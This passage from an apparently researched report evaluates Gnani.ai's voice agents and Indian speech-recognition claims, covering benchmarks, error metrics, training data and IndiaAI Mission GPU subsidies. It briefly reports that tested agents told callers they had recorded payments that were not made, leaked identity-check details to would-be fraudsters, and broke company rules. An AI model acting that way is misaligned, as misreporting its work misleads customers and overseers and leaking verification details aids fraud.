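Voice-to-voice systems had a much smaller advantage in the electricity-bill test. The six voice-to-voice systems had median delays of 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, compared with 2.0 to 5.3 seconds for the other eight. But the middle values of the two groups were almost the same, at about 2.2 and 2.3 seconds. In the bank-card test, one voice-to-voice model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Native Audio, took 16 seconds. Removing the text stages makes a quick reply possible, but the model still has to choose an action and wait for the database.

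Fast systems can also handle interruptions badly. In the tests by Ray and colleagues, OpenAI's model had the shortest delay, at 0.9 seconds, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no response, such as a cough or an "mm-hmm". xAI's model interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns.

The evidence is weaker for emotion. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four models that take in audio with cascades that use the speech recogniser Whisper. One task was to name the emotion in lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. The best cascade, which had only the words, scored 51.8%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also had the sound, scored 51.9%, and the other three audio models scored between 30% and 44%. Gemini did better at detecting sarcasm, with 68% against 60%.

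Billa suggests that many such models rebuild a transcript internally. In two of them, Billa decoded words of the transcript from the intermediate layers, and performance collapsed when the text information was erased. Billa also paired Whisper with the language model used inside Ultravox, one of the audio models. When both systems put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, so Ultravox was in effect a cascade with a hidden transcript.

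These results only partly test Gopalan's claim. Billa's models are older than those in the other comparisons, and they reply in text, so the experiments didn't test whether a voice-to-voice model can speak with suitable emotion. But they show that a model can receive tone in its input and still not use it.

Gopalan did not specify what he meant by accuracy. If he meant completing the caller's task, the best systems of each design scored almost the same in the tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, with 73.9% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 73.6% for a cascade from ElevenLabs. Cascades took the top three places in the bank-card test in July 2026. Voice-to-voice systems took the top four in the electricity-bill test two months later, though several of them were newer models. Both tests therefore compare particular models as much as the two designs.

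The best argument for his position is how the systems handle accents. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave the callers French accents, the cascades' task completion fell by 10 percentage points on average, while none of the voice-to-voice systems became significantly less accurate. With café noise added as well, the cascades lost 19 points and the voice-to-voice systems lost at most five. A similar advantage would be valuable in India, which has many accents, but French-accented English is a poor proxy for speech that mixes Hindi and English.

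Billa's results on noise show the opposite. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, against 2.6 for the best cascade. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Billa's cascades all used Whisper, a recogniser that handles noise unusually well, while the phone-call simulations used many different recognisers, some of them much weaker. If so, a company with a very good recogniser for Indian telephone calls, as Gnani.ai says it has, would gain less from giving up its cascade.

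The voice-to-voice systems also broke the company's rules in a larger share of conversations, by 24.6 percentage points on average. Bogavelli and colleagues caution that an agent has more chances to break a rule when it gets further into a task. The higher rate would still be a reason for a regulated insurer to test carefully before switching.

People sometimes prefer voice agents that complete fewer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* ranks systems by people's preferences in blind, live conversations on subjects such as booking a dental appointment. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice-to-voice model, ranked first but succeeded at only 74.6% of its tasks, while the ElevenLabs cascade ranked fifth and succeeded at 90.5%. People evidently care a lot about a pleasant voice and a quick answer, even when the agent fails at the task.

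### Inya VoiceOS and the 14-billion-parameter model

Gnani.ai released Inya VoiceOS, a model with 5 billion parameters, as a research preview, an early version for people to try. The company said it had trained the model on more than 14 million hours of speech, about 1,600 years of continuous audio, and over 8 trillion text tokens, then used another 1.2 million hours of speech to prepare it for specific tasks. According to the company, the model supports more than 15 Indian languages and can handle callers who talk over it or correct themselves mid-sentence. It produces audio with 24,000 measurements a second, three times what an ordinary telephone line carries, so callers on such a line would not hear the full quality.

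The Week's copy of the October 2024 release about the company's first such model gives a headline figure of 10 million calls a day. The company's own copy, *Groundbreaking LLM for Speech Automation Supports 14 Languages* (2024), now shows an update date of 31 March 2025 and gives a figure of 30 million voice interactions a day. If the new figure was there by that date, the company was using it a year before the investment, which makes a sudden tripling of calls in early 2026 less likely.

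Computing costs are another reason to doubt that these are full conversations. The cheapest system in the bank-card test cost about 1.6 US cents (₹1.50) in computing per call, about 30 times Gnani.ai's FY25 revenue per interaction. Gnani.ai runs its own models and may pay much less, but a 30-fold saving would be remarkable.

Some reports in March and an unsigned company profile updated on 22 April described the planned 14-billion-parameter version as finished, while other reports said it was still to come. Both could be true, because a company can train a model months before customers can use it. Gnani.ai does not appear to have released the larger model by early December 2026. In June its website listed a speech-to-speech model, Warp, without giving its size.

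There also seem to be no independent tests of either version. Gnani.ai does not appear in the comparisons discussed above or on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which has 49 entries, including several from small companies. For his own model, Gopalan's claims about speed, emotion and accuracy therefore rest on the company's word.

Much of what Gnani.ai offers developers is still parts for cascades. Its LiveKit plug-in supplies speech recognition and synthesis, and its main speech release since the investment, Prisma v2.5, is a recogniser. The name VoiceOS also once referred to a system built from such parts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gnani.ai Unveils Vachana STT to Tackle India's Speech AI Gap* described speech-to-text as the first layer of the coming VoiceOS, but the model later launched under that name is supposed to skip that stage.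 The company has not said what share of its customers' calls each design handles.

### How often agents complete the task

Researchers usually test voice agents with simulated callers. Software plays a customer with a goal and speaks to the agent, which can use tools on a practice database. The researchers then check whether the agent made the right changes to the database. Four such tests appeared in 2026.

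| Test | Tasks | Systems | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, March | 278 in retail, airlines and telecoms | 3 | 31–51% with clear audio, 26–38% with noise, accents and interruptions |
| Bogavelli and colleagues, May | 213 in airlines, health-care staffing and IT support, five attempts each | 12 | 34–74% |
| Meyer and colleagues, July | 100 on bank cards, three attempts each | 11 | 43–71% |
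| Meyer and colleagues, September | 100 on electricity bills, three attempts each | 14 | 17–45% |

The percentages are not comparable from row to row. The electricity-bill calls were deliberately hard. Each caller made two to four requests, and Meyer and colleagues picked the calls from about 2,000 combinations using a model that predicted which ones an agent would fail. Both VAmoS papers come entirely from employees of Veris AI, who have a commercial interest in showing that voice agents need testing because the company runs the simulation platform.

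The March figures are out of date. Ray and colleagues compared the voice agents they tested with GPT-5, which completed 85% of the tasks in text. On the newer τ-Voice 2.0, Artificial Analysis lists the voice model Phonic 1.1 at 82.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%. The rise does not seem to come from an easier test, because GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model in the March study, scores 38.8% on the new version, between its earlier results of 49% with clear audio and 35% under realistic conditions.

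The agents' reliability is lower than these averages. Bogavelli and colleagues repeated every task five times and counted an attempt as accurate only if the agent completed the task, kept to the facts and rules, and spoke the important details correctly. The best system was accurate in half of its attempts. No system had more than a 28% chance of being accurate in all five attempts at a typical task. An insurer that tries an agent only once on each kind of call will therefore tend to overestimate its reliability.

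When agents failed in the electricity-bill test, it was mostly because they didn't take the required action. They followed the rule against opening accounts before the identity check on 99% of calls, but made the correct account changes on only 55%. The completion rate fell from 56% for callers with two requests to 24% for callers with four. A television in the background cut the completion rate from 39% to 9%, because agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or stopped partway through their own replies.

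Security was also uneven. In the bank-card test, agents almost always resisted callers who posed as bank employees or branch managers. But they handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly when callers who had failed the identity check probed for which detail was wrong, information that would help a fraudster get in.

None of the four tests includes results for Hindi or for Hindi mixed with English. They also mostly cover incoming calls, in which the customer decides what to discuss. Vardhan points out that a payment reminder, by contrast, begins with a known purpose. Debt collection is one of the main uses of Gnani.ai's agents, so part of their work is probably easier than these tests.

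### How many real calls end with the problem solved

In call centres, "containment" is the share of calls that an automated system resolves without passing them to a human. Counting every call without a transfer as resolved overstates this share, because some callers give up and others wrongly believe that the agent has done what they asked.

In the electricity-bill test, agents transferred fewer than 8% of calls to a human, so a manager who counted only transfers would report containment above 90%. Yet the agents completed only 29% of calls correctly. The simulated callers also missed many of the failures. They considered their goal met on 2,072 calls, but 54% of those had failed. A caller could hear the agent say it had recorded a payment, but couldn't see the account. Companies often collect customer satisfaction scores right after a call, so those scores could hide the same errors.

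Karta AI, the company in Vardhan's article, says that on real calls at one Indian home-loan company, its agents resolve about 70% of borrowers' queries from start to finish, at roughly half the previous cost per query. Its examples include the status of a loan payout, account statements and the release of property documents. Several of these need only a lookup or a standard document, so the 70% rate may not hold for disputes or changes of terms. The figure is also the vendor's own and comes from a single client. Vardhan notes that a real advantage would have to appear in harder requests and over repeated use.

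Gnani.ai's company page gives a "revenue impact" of more than $10 billion but doesn't give the share of calls resolved. A bank or insurer using the software could work out that share from its own records by checking whether each promised change reached the customer's account and how many callers rang back about the same problem within a week.

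## How accurately the software recognises Indian languages

Accuracy in Indian languages matters to callers because one misheard digit can make a call fail. It also matters to the investment, since Aavishkaar's Shilpa Maheshwari said Gnani.ai's many languages were the turning point in the decision.

### What "multilingual" can mean

Vendors often call a speech product multilingual because they list many languages for it, but callers need it to recognise their own language well, which is harder. Many Indian callers also mix two languages in one sentence, which a product may handle badly even if it recognises each language on its own.

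Gnani.ai gives different counts of the languages it supports, from ten for Prisma v2.5 to more than 40 with dialects included. Its guide for buyers, *How to Benchmark an STT API on Indian Languages*, lists 12. The two not counted for Prisma v2.5 are probably Assamese and English, because the company's accuracy tests cover the other ten. In December 2025 the company claimed "over fifteen". Dialects have no agreed boundaries, so the highest count could grow without any change in the software.

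Other Indian developers list more languages than Gnani.ai. Sarvam AI's Saaras v3 covers the 22 languages that India's constitution recognises, plus English. Indic-Transcribe, a model from a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, covers 26, according to Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026). *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents a free model for 65 languages and dialects.

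A long list of supported languages can include some that the software recognises very poorly. SraVaani gets about 94% of words wrong in Nyishi, a language of north-eastern India, though Nyishi counts as one of the 65 languages. Large companies' software can also do badly in widely spoken languages. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested recognisers on farming speech. Google's had the lowest error rate in Hindi, at 16.2%, but its error rate in Odia was 70.7%.

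Ten languages may be enough for most of Gnani.ai's customers. Developers the company surveyed in 2026 wanted at least eight Indian languages, according to ChannelDrive's *Gnani.ai Unveils Report on the State of ASR Across Indic Languages*. They also reported a gap of nearly 60% between the accuracy they expected and the accuracy they got.

### How to count errors

The usual measure is the word error rate, or WER. It compares the software's transcript with one that people have checked:

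WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the checked transcript. In an example from Gnani.ai's *How We Benchmark ASR Models*, a speaker says "aapka loan approved ho gaya hai" (your loan has been approved), and the software writes "aapka lone ho nahi gaya hai", changing "loan" to "lone", dropping "approved" and adding "nahi" (not). Three errors in six words give a WER of 50%. WER can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

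The character error rate, or CER, applies the same formula to characters:

CER = (Sc + Dc + Ic) ÷ Nc

The character error rate (CER) helps with languages such as Tamil, where one word can express what takes several in English. If a speaker uses the everyday Tamil word "avanga" (they) and the software writes the formal "avargal", the word error rate (WER) for that word is 100%. The CER is 60%, because in Tamil script the software has changed one of the original five characters and added two.

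Neither WER nor CER reflects how serious a mistake is. When Gnani.ai launched Prisma v2.5, it gave the example of a caller who says "mereko loan chahiye thees karod rupaye ka. Kab tak milega?" (I need a loan of 30 crore rupees. When will I get it?). A competitor's software transcribes "thees" (thirty) as "theen" (three), so the lender receives a request for ₹3 crore. The company says this misstates the amount by ₹30 crore, though the difference is ₹27 crore. One wrong word in ten is a WER of 10%, but leaving out "ka" (of) would give the same WER without misleading anyone. The CER for the wrong amount is even lower, at about 2% of the letters in the company's spelling.

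A test can give more weight to errors in important words. When the farming test did this for agricultural terms, Sarvam's error rate in Telugu fell from 46.5% to 32.5%, which means its recogniser was more accurate on those terms than on other words. A lender could do the same with amounts, dates and account numbers.

Spelling also makes accuracy hard to measure. Many words have several accepted spellings in Indian scripts, and a speaker's English words may be written in either the Indian or the Latin script. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, had three people transcribe each of 5,050 Hindi recordings. When the researchers scored one person's transcripts against another's, the "error rate" was 10–13%. Ten recognisers had an average error rate of 24.8% against a single transcript, but 17.8% when the researchers accepted any of the three versions of a word. The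 ranking of the ten systems stayed the same, so a single transcript can still show which system is better, though it is a poor guide to how many words a system gets wrong.

### What Gnani.ai claimed for Prisma v2.5

In June 2026 the company said Prisma v2.5's error rate was 15% lower in rural Hindi and 18% lower in Dravidian languages, the South Indian family that includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 20% to 17% would count as 15%. Business Today reported that the comparison was with models from ElevenLabs, Deepgram and Sarvam, but the detailed results on Gnani.ai's launch page include Microsoft instead of Deepgram.

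The claim about Dravidian languages also differs between versions. The launch page applies it to these languages in general, while *Gnani AI Unveils Prisma v2.5 with Industry-Leading Speech Recognition for India*, the release in Digital Terminal, limits it to noisy conditions. Both versions use word error rate (WER), although the launch page also calls WER "structurally broken" for Dravidian scripts and recommends character error rate (CER).

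The company's best-known claim, first place in eight of nine languages, comes from selected tests. Over all its tests, Prisma came first in 27 of 49 evaluations (55%), more than the other three systems combined, but its wins seem to be concentrated in a few tests. The eight-of-nine result appears to refer to Kathbath, a collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud, and to a version of it with added noise. If Prisma won eight languages on each, those two tests account for 16 of its 27 wins, and a rural Hindi test adds one more. It would then have won only 10 of the other 30 evaluations, not much better than the one in four that each system would average if all four were equally good.

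### Rural Hindi and the missing Sarvam figure

The rural test is GramVaani, a set of Hindi recordings from community radio. Gnani.ai considers it one of the two public tests closest to real calls. The launch page's summary gives scores for rivals ElevenLabs and Microsoft but not for Sarvam, the Indian rival. The buyers' guide has a Sarvam score, but from another test that seems older because it used the previous ElevenLabs model.

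| System | WER in the buyers' guide | WER in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gnani.ai | 26.2% | 22.0% |
| Sarvam | 26.7% | Not in the summary |
| Microsoft | 29.9% | 26.4% |
| ElevenLabs | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Deepgram | 35.2% | Not compared |

In the guide, Gnani.ai leads Sarvam by only half a percentage point. The guide says a test needs about 400 recordings per condition to measure WER to within one point, so a lead this small means little unless the test was much larger.

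The June result allows an estimate of Sarvam's newer score. If Prisma's 22.0% error rate is 15% lower than a rival's, the rival scored about 25.9%. Neither ElevenLabs nor Microsoft had that score, so the rival may be Sarvam. If so, Prisma leads Sarvam by about four points on rural Hindi.

Even so, 22.0% is high, since Gnani.ai advises buyers to aim for a WER below 12% for Hindi on the telephone. Prisma misses that target by ten percentage points on the test the company recommends for rural callers, although the company describes it on the launch page as the first model that can "reliably serve" them.

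A much smaller free model, SraVaani, may already do slightly better. ARTPARK-IISc, the research group behind it, reports a WER of 20.9% on GramVaani. This figure needs some caution. The group's paper puts the model's average over eight Hindi tests at 14.0%, while its model page gives 12.4%. Pulikodan and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's training and test recordings come from related collections, which tends to make a test easier.

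### Accuracy in noise

Under the heading "When audio degrades, competing models collapse", Gnani.ai compares results on Kathbath with those on its noisy version. Averaged over nine languages, the error rate rose by 12.2 points for ElevenLabs, 7.8 for Microsoft, 3.6 for Prisma and 2.6 for Sarvam. By Gnani.ai's own numbers, then, Sarvam's model handles added noise better than Prisma does. Prisma's best result was in Hindi, where its error rate went from 7.6% to 7.9%.

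The noise in this test is artificial, and real noise can be much harder to handle. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested ten recognisers, not including Gnani.ai's, on recordings from volunteers in the field and on difficult audio from internet videos. The best systems had average error rates of roughly 10–15% on the field recordings and 27–34% on the videos. Amazon's error rate rose from 12.2% on the first to 36.8% on the second. Sarvam's Saaras performed fairly well overall, but a ringing telephone in the background pushed its error rate to 80% or more, while other systems stayed at 22–28%. Two of the paper's six authors work at Sarvam, so bias against the company is unlikely to explain this result.

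### How the company tests

Gnani.ai sends every recording to the same online service that a paying customer would use, for its own model and for its competitors'. It doesn't remove noise beforehand or correct the transcripts afterwards. Before scoring, it makes all letters lower case and deletes punctuation. It then adds up the errors over the whole collection and divides by the total number of words. Averaging the score of each recording instead would give a two-word reply as much influence as a long sentence. (The sample code in the company's buyers' guide does average them this way, so a buyer who copies it will get figures that don't match the company's.)

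This is a good way to compare systems on public recordings. Its main weakness is that Kathbath's recordings are more detailed than phone calls, with 16,000 measurements of sound per second, twice as many as an ordinary phone line carries. Gnani.ai says in the guide that clean Kathbath scores don't reliably predict accuracy on a buyer's calls. It also says that vendors choose tests that show their systems at their best, which is a reason to be suspicious of its own eight-of-nine claim.

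The company also argues that some competitors' scores are misleading because a language model tidies up their transcripts. For example, a Tamil speaker might use the informal word for "they" and the language model might change it to the formal one. If the reference transcript is also in formal Tamil, the system gets a better score for writing something the caller didn't say. Gnani.ai says such systems can also make a caller sound more respectful than she was, and can drop short replies such as "haan" (yes). That could matter a great deal if the caller was consenting to a payment.

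Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of rewriting. The ElevenLabs model sometimes replaced an English word with its translation, for example writing part of "provide" in Chinese. A recogniser working only from sound would not make that mistake. All such switches into unrelated languages affected just 0.14% of the recordings.

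Short replies are a wider problem. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) found that Amazon's error rate was 10.5% on recordings longer than five seconds and 18.7% on those under two seconds, and that Microsoft's rose by a similar amount. Short replies contain less context. The most accurate system in that study was Sarvam Audio, which has a language model at its core. A language model can make a transcript less faithful, but it doesn't have to, and some of the best current results on spontaneous Indian speech come from systems that use one.

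Sarvam AI uses language models for scoring. It argues that ordinary WER penalises valid spellings, and it adds scores for whether a transcript keeps the speaker's intention and important details. These scores would catch the error in the loan example better than WER does, but they depend on another model's judgement. Gnani.ai's launch page includes a similar comparison with scores "corrected" by a language model, and the company says its lead grows in most languages.

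### Hindi and English in one sentence

Gnani.ai's public tests largely leave out code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or sentence. In its account of the method, the company says that the recordings are mostly in one language each and that mixed speech needs separate tests. This is a serious gap for a company whose typical caller asks about her "EMI" and "due date" in a Hindi sentence. On the launch page, Gnani.ai describes one test set, MUCS 2021, as a code-switching collection but gives no separate score for mixed speech.

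On Hindi mixed with English in noisy phone calls, the guide puts Gnani.ai's WER at 9%, compared with 11–14% for other Indian models and 14–16% for global cloud providers. The recordings came from working call centres, so they are more realistic than Kathbath, but outsiders can't repeat the test, and the calls may closely resemble those in the training data. Oddly, the company reports a much higher WER, 22%, on rural Hindi. The call-centre speakers may have been easier to understand, or the software may recognise banking vocabulary much better than that of village radio.

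Outside tests confirm that mixed speech is harder. In the Hindi benchmark by Pulikodan and colleagues, all ten systems mistook English words for other words more often than they did Hindi ones. The gap was small for Google's Chirp 3, which got 10.2% of Hindi words and 12.8% of English words wrong in this way, but much larger for Shrutam, an Indian model, at 12.8% and 28.3%. A lender therefore can't judge from a good score in plain Hindi how well a system will recognise English terms such as "EMI".

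Scores for mixed speech also depend on what the tester accepts. Humyn Labs' *BRIDGE Report*, an April 2026 test of 14 recognisers, gives a system no credit for the words "data backup" if it writes them in Hindi script. Deepgram scored 0.906 out of 1 on this measure, and Sarvam's Saaras v3 scored 0.161. This would matter to a bank whose software searches transcripts for English terms. A language model reading the transcript may understand either script, in which case Sarvam's low score matters much less.

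### Voice of India

The largest independent test of Indian speech recognition is Voice of India, by researchers at IIT Madras and Josh Talks, an Indian online platform. They published it in April 2026 and updated the results in August. It has 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages. Pairs of volunteers held unscripted conversations online, often on cheap smartphones with poor connections. The researchers chose recordings from 139 regions in proportion to population.

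The researchers scored each transcript against a list of accepted versions of each word. If the speaker said "colour" in a Hindi sentence, the recogniser could write it in Hindi or English letters. Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated many of the variants from the transcripts of the systems being tested, and a second pass removed invalid ones. When at least four of the eight best systems agreed on a version missing from the list, the researchers checked it, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. A system that joins the test later might be at a small disadvantage, because its spellings did not influence the lists.

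In April, Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate in 13 of the 15 languages by the researchers' count, but in 12 according to their table, where another model was 0.1 points ahead in Maithili. No system stayed below 20%, the researchers' rough limit for practical use, in all the languages it covered. By August three systems did, in tests on 14 languages that did not include Maithili. Saaras v3 had the lowest error rate in 11 of the 14. The table shows some of the August error rates.

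| Language | Saaras v3 | Gemini 3 Pro | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Bengali | 5.2% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Kannada | 8.8% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Tamil | 9.1% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Telugu | 13.5% | 18.3% | 19.6% |
| Bhojpuri | 17.9% | 15.3% | 17.6% |

These numbers can't be compared with Prisma's, because the recordings are different and the scoring is more generous. Gnani.ai does not appear in either version of the results. The researchers offer to run their private test on request, so the company could ask to be tested.

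A language's average error rate can also hide large differences between places. In the April test, error rates averaged over four systems ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat in Kerala. Most districts in the Hindi-speaking north were below 10%. Error rates were highest for people who had moved away from their home region. For speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a central Indian language, they were 55–65% in Tamil Nadu. *Vimarsha* found a similar split within Gnani.ai's home state of Karnataka, where the most accurate system got 18% of words wrong in Hassan, in the south, and 55% in Koppal, in the north.

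### Why the researchers keep their test private

Bhogale and colleagues keep most of the Voice of India recordings private because they think public tests encourage overfitting, in which a model gets very good at particular examples without getting equally good at new ones. This can happen even if nobody cheats. When a developer repeatedly trains several versions of a model and keeps whichever does best on the same public recordings, the model ends up suiting those recordings unusually well. Training data from the internet may also contain the test recordings by accident.

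A comparison of six models on Voice of India, a private test made from unscripted phone conversations, and FLEURS, a public test from Google, found that models with strong FLEURS scores often did much worse on Voice of India. This doesn't prove overfitting, because FLEURS contains people reading aloud, which is easier for any recogniser than unscripted conversation. Because Voice of India is private, outsiders also can't check all its transcripts for mistakes.

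The argument applies to Gnani.ai because its June results come from well-known datasets, nearly all of them public. The company says none of the test recordings were in its training data. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but nobody outside the company can check it. Even if it is true, the software could still have overfitted more slowly, through repeated selection of the versions that scored best on these datasets.

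Sarvam also advertises results on tests it chose. It reported a WER of about 19.3% for Saaras v3 on ten languages of IndicVoices, another public collection, according to Shivam's *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI*. The difference is that outsiders have since tested Sarvam's models several times and usually ranked them at or near the top.

Humyn Labs' test seems to be the only outside one that includes Gnani.ai. Vachana v3, an earlier Gnani.ai recogniser, had a word error rate of 35.6% and ranked 11th of 14. Saaras v3 had a rate of 18.9% and ElevenLabs 8.5%. But Vachana's result apparently comes from just four recordings, compared with 85 for Saaras and 331 for ElevenLabs. Those four could easily have been unusually difficult, so the result is weak evidence of Vachana's accuracy. The test also came out two months before Prisma v2.5, Gnani.ai's current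 recogniser, so it provides no evidence about that version.

### One million hours or 14 million

In December 2025, Gnani.ai said it had trained Vachana on over one million hours of speech. For Prisma v2.5, it claims 14 million hours, "14x more than any competitor". The comparison is probably with Sarvam, which says it used more than one million hours for Saaras v3.

The company's page for the older *Gnani Vachana* also gives 14 million hours, so it may not have collected 13 million hours in six months. The two numbers probably describe different stages of training, like the 14 million and 1.2 million hours the company gave for Inya VoiceOS.

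SraVaani shows how two such stages can work. Pulikodan and colleagues first trained their model on about 31,000 hours of speech without transcripts. A program hid parts of each recording, and the model had to distinguish each missing part from 50 wrong ones. This taught it the patterns of Indian speech but not how to write it down. In an intermediate stage, the researchers matched recordings with the pictures that speakers were describing. Finally, they used about 31,000 hours of transcribed speech to teach the model which words go with which sounds.

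People almost certainly did not transcribe all of Gnani.ai's 14 million hours of audio. Even if transcribing an hour of speech took only an hour, the work would occupy 7,000 people for a year. Most of the audio must therefore have had no transcript or one made by software. Software can produce transcripts cheaply, but a new model trained on them may reproduce their mistakes. The company gives no breakdown, so "14 times more data" could mean 14 times more raw audio but no more checked transcripts, which are more expensive and often more useful.

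SraVaani's results also suggest that the quantity of audio matters less than the slogan implies. Prisma had roughly 450 times as much audio as SraVaani's first stage, yet the two models score about a point apart on rural Hindi. Prisma's larger dataset may help more on bank calls, but no public test compares the models on those.

Gnani.ai calls the recordings "proprietary" and "real-world", and says they contain regional dialects, background noise and mixed languages. "Proprietary" means that the company controls the data, but doesn't identify the speakers. Customers' phone calls are an obvious possible source, but probably not enough on their own. At ₹1 a minute, the company's FY25 revenue would pay for about 25,000 hours of conversation a day. At that volume, reaching 14 million hours would take a year and a half, even if the company kept every recording, and at a more normal price it would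 take several years. Recordings of calls between people, which the company's analysis software processes, could have supplied much of the rest.

The announcements don't mention whether the speakers consented. By contrast, the Voice of India researchers paid their volunteers, obtained their informed consent and had an ethics committee approve the project. If Gnani.ai did use customers' calls, the usual notice that a bank may record a conversation would not make clear to callers that their voices could help train a product sold to other companies. A bank considering the software has reason to ask about this, because its own customers' calls might become training data too.

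## Sovereign AI and the support of the IndiaAI Mission

Training speech models takes more computing power than a company of Gnani.ai's size could easily afford. Through the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government gave Gnani.ai the use of about 1,500 NVIDIA processors for a year. This access was worth well over the $10 million the company raised in March 2026. The purpose was to build a "sovereign" voice model for India, though people use that word to mean quite different things.

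### How the Mission supports developers

The Indian cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion. *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024) reports that 44% of the budget was for computing and 19% for a centre that develops Indian models.

The government doesn't buy the processors itself. It asks cloud companies to bid an hourly price for each type of graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains AI models. The lowest bid sets the price, and other companies can join if they match it. In January 2025 the lowest bid for an NVIDIA H100 on a one-year rental was ₹130 an hour, against a published market price of ₹352.50, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). (MeitY is India's IT ministry.)

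The same announcement opened a call for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Applicants had to train on Indian data. The ministry would judge their team, technical plan, timetable, budget and likely benefit to society. The ministry's Abhishek Singh said in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* that applicants could start from an existing open-source model if they convinced the experts. So Gnani.ai's use of NVIDIA's Nemotron models doesn't by itself break the rules.

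The ministry had received 506 proposals by 30 April 2025. It chose Sarvam AI that month, and Gnani.ai, Soket AI and Gan AI on 30 May, according to MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Gnani.ai was to build a 14-billion-parameter voice model that could process speech in several languages in real time and reason about it. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said each team must be "among the top five in the world" in its field, as quoted in The Week's *India AI 3 more startups to build indigenous foundation model*.

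### What Gnani.ai received

In September 2025 the ministry allotted Gnani.ai 12,994,560 GPU-hours over 360 days on H100 and newer H200 processors (JM Financial Services, 2025). This equals 1,504 processors running day and night, or about 4% of the Mission's pool of 34,333. The supplier, Indian cloud company E2E Networks, valued the order at about ₹177 crore.

The table compares this with three other allotments. The figures come from Agarwal's *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost; BharatGen bags largest share* (2025), Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* and India Infoline's *E2E Networks Wins ₹88 Crore GPU Infrastructure Contract from IndiaAI* (2025).

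| Developer | Processors | Value |
|---|---|---|
| BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay | Not given | ₹989 crore, including staff and data |
| Sarvam AI | 4,096 H100 | ₹247 crore |
| Gnani.ai | 1,504 H100 and H200 | ₹177 crore |
| Gan AI | 1,024 H200 | ₹88 crore |

Gnani.ai's order works out at ₹136 per GPU-hour, which is oddly high. The lowest one-year bids were ₹130 for an H100 and ₹98 for an H200, and Gan AI's order matches the H200 bid exactly. The ₹177 crore total for Gnani.ai's order may include India's 18% tax on services, in which case the computing cost about ₹150 crore. At the published market price for H100s, the same hours would have cost ₹458 crore, though large customers rarely pay list prices.

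At the exchange rate of the March round, the ₹177 crore in GPU-hours is worth about $19 million, which is 1.9 times the $10 million Gnani.ai announced and 2.6 times the ₹67.9 crore in the share filing. GPU-hours expire, and Gnani.ai can't use them to pay a sales team in Japan, but they free cash for such expenses. If the company had bought the same hours at the same price, it would have spent the whole $10 million and still needed another ₹83 crore.

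The Mission also helps developers pay for data and staff, according to Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products*, an August 2026 review for the Indian policy institute IMPRI. No figure is public for any such payment to Gnani.ai, so the company's total support may be higher.

Official totals are little help in checking these sums. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Vaishnaw told Parliament in July 2026 that the Mission had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. Gnani.ai's allotment alone is 13 million, so the minister's figure presumably leaves out the foundation models.

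### Who pays, and what the government gets

Reports differ on how much of the computing cost the government covers. Outlook Business, citing Moneycontrol, put the subsidy at 100% for training foundation models and 40% for other uses. But the same article gives Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore on a ₹246.71 crore project, which is 40%.

Full support is more plausible for Gnani.ai. With a 40% subsidy, the company would have owed about ₹106 crore, twice its FY25 revenue and more than it raised in March. Das (2025) also reported in *India AI Mission scales up with 16k GPUs, new models* that the selected startups would get the chips free.

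"Free" support may still involve giving up shares. IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models* described a plan to start with grants or computing credits, paid out as developers reached milestones, and then move to "equity-based funding". Sarvam has since given the government debentures, a form of debt, that must convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026) reported that the government expected to end up with 1–2% of the company.

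At Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation, such a stake is worth roughly ₹140–280 crore. That range includes both the full cost of Sarvam's computing and the 60% left after the subsidy (₹148 crore), but not the subsidy alone. So the government may have given 40% of the cost outright and taken debentures for the rest, which would explain why reports mention both percentages.

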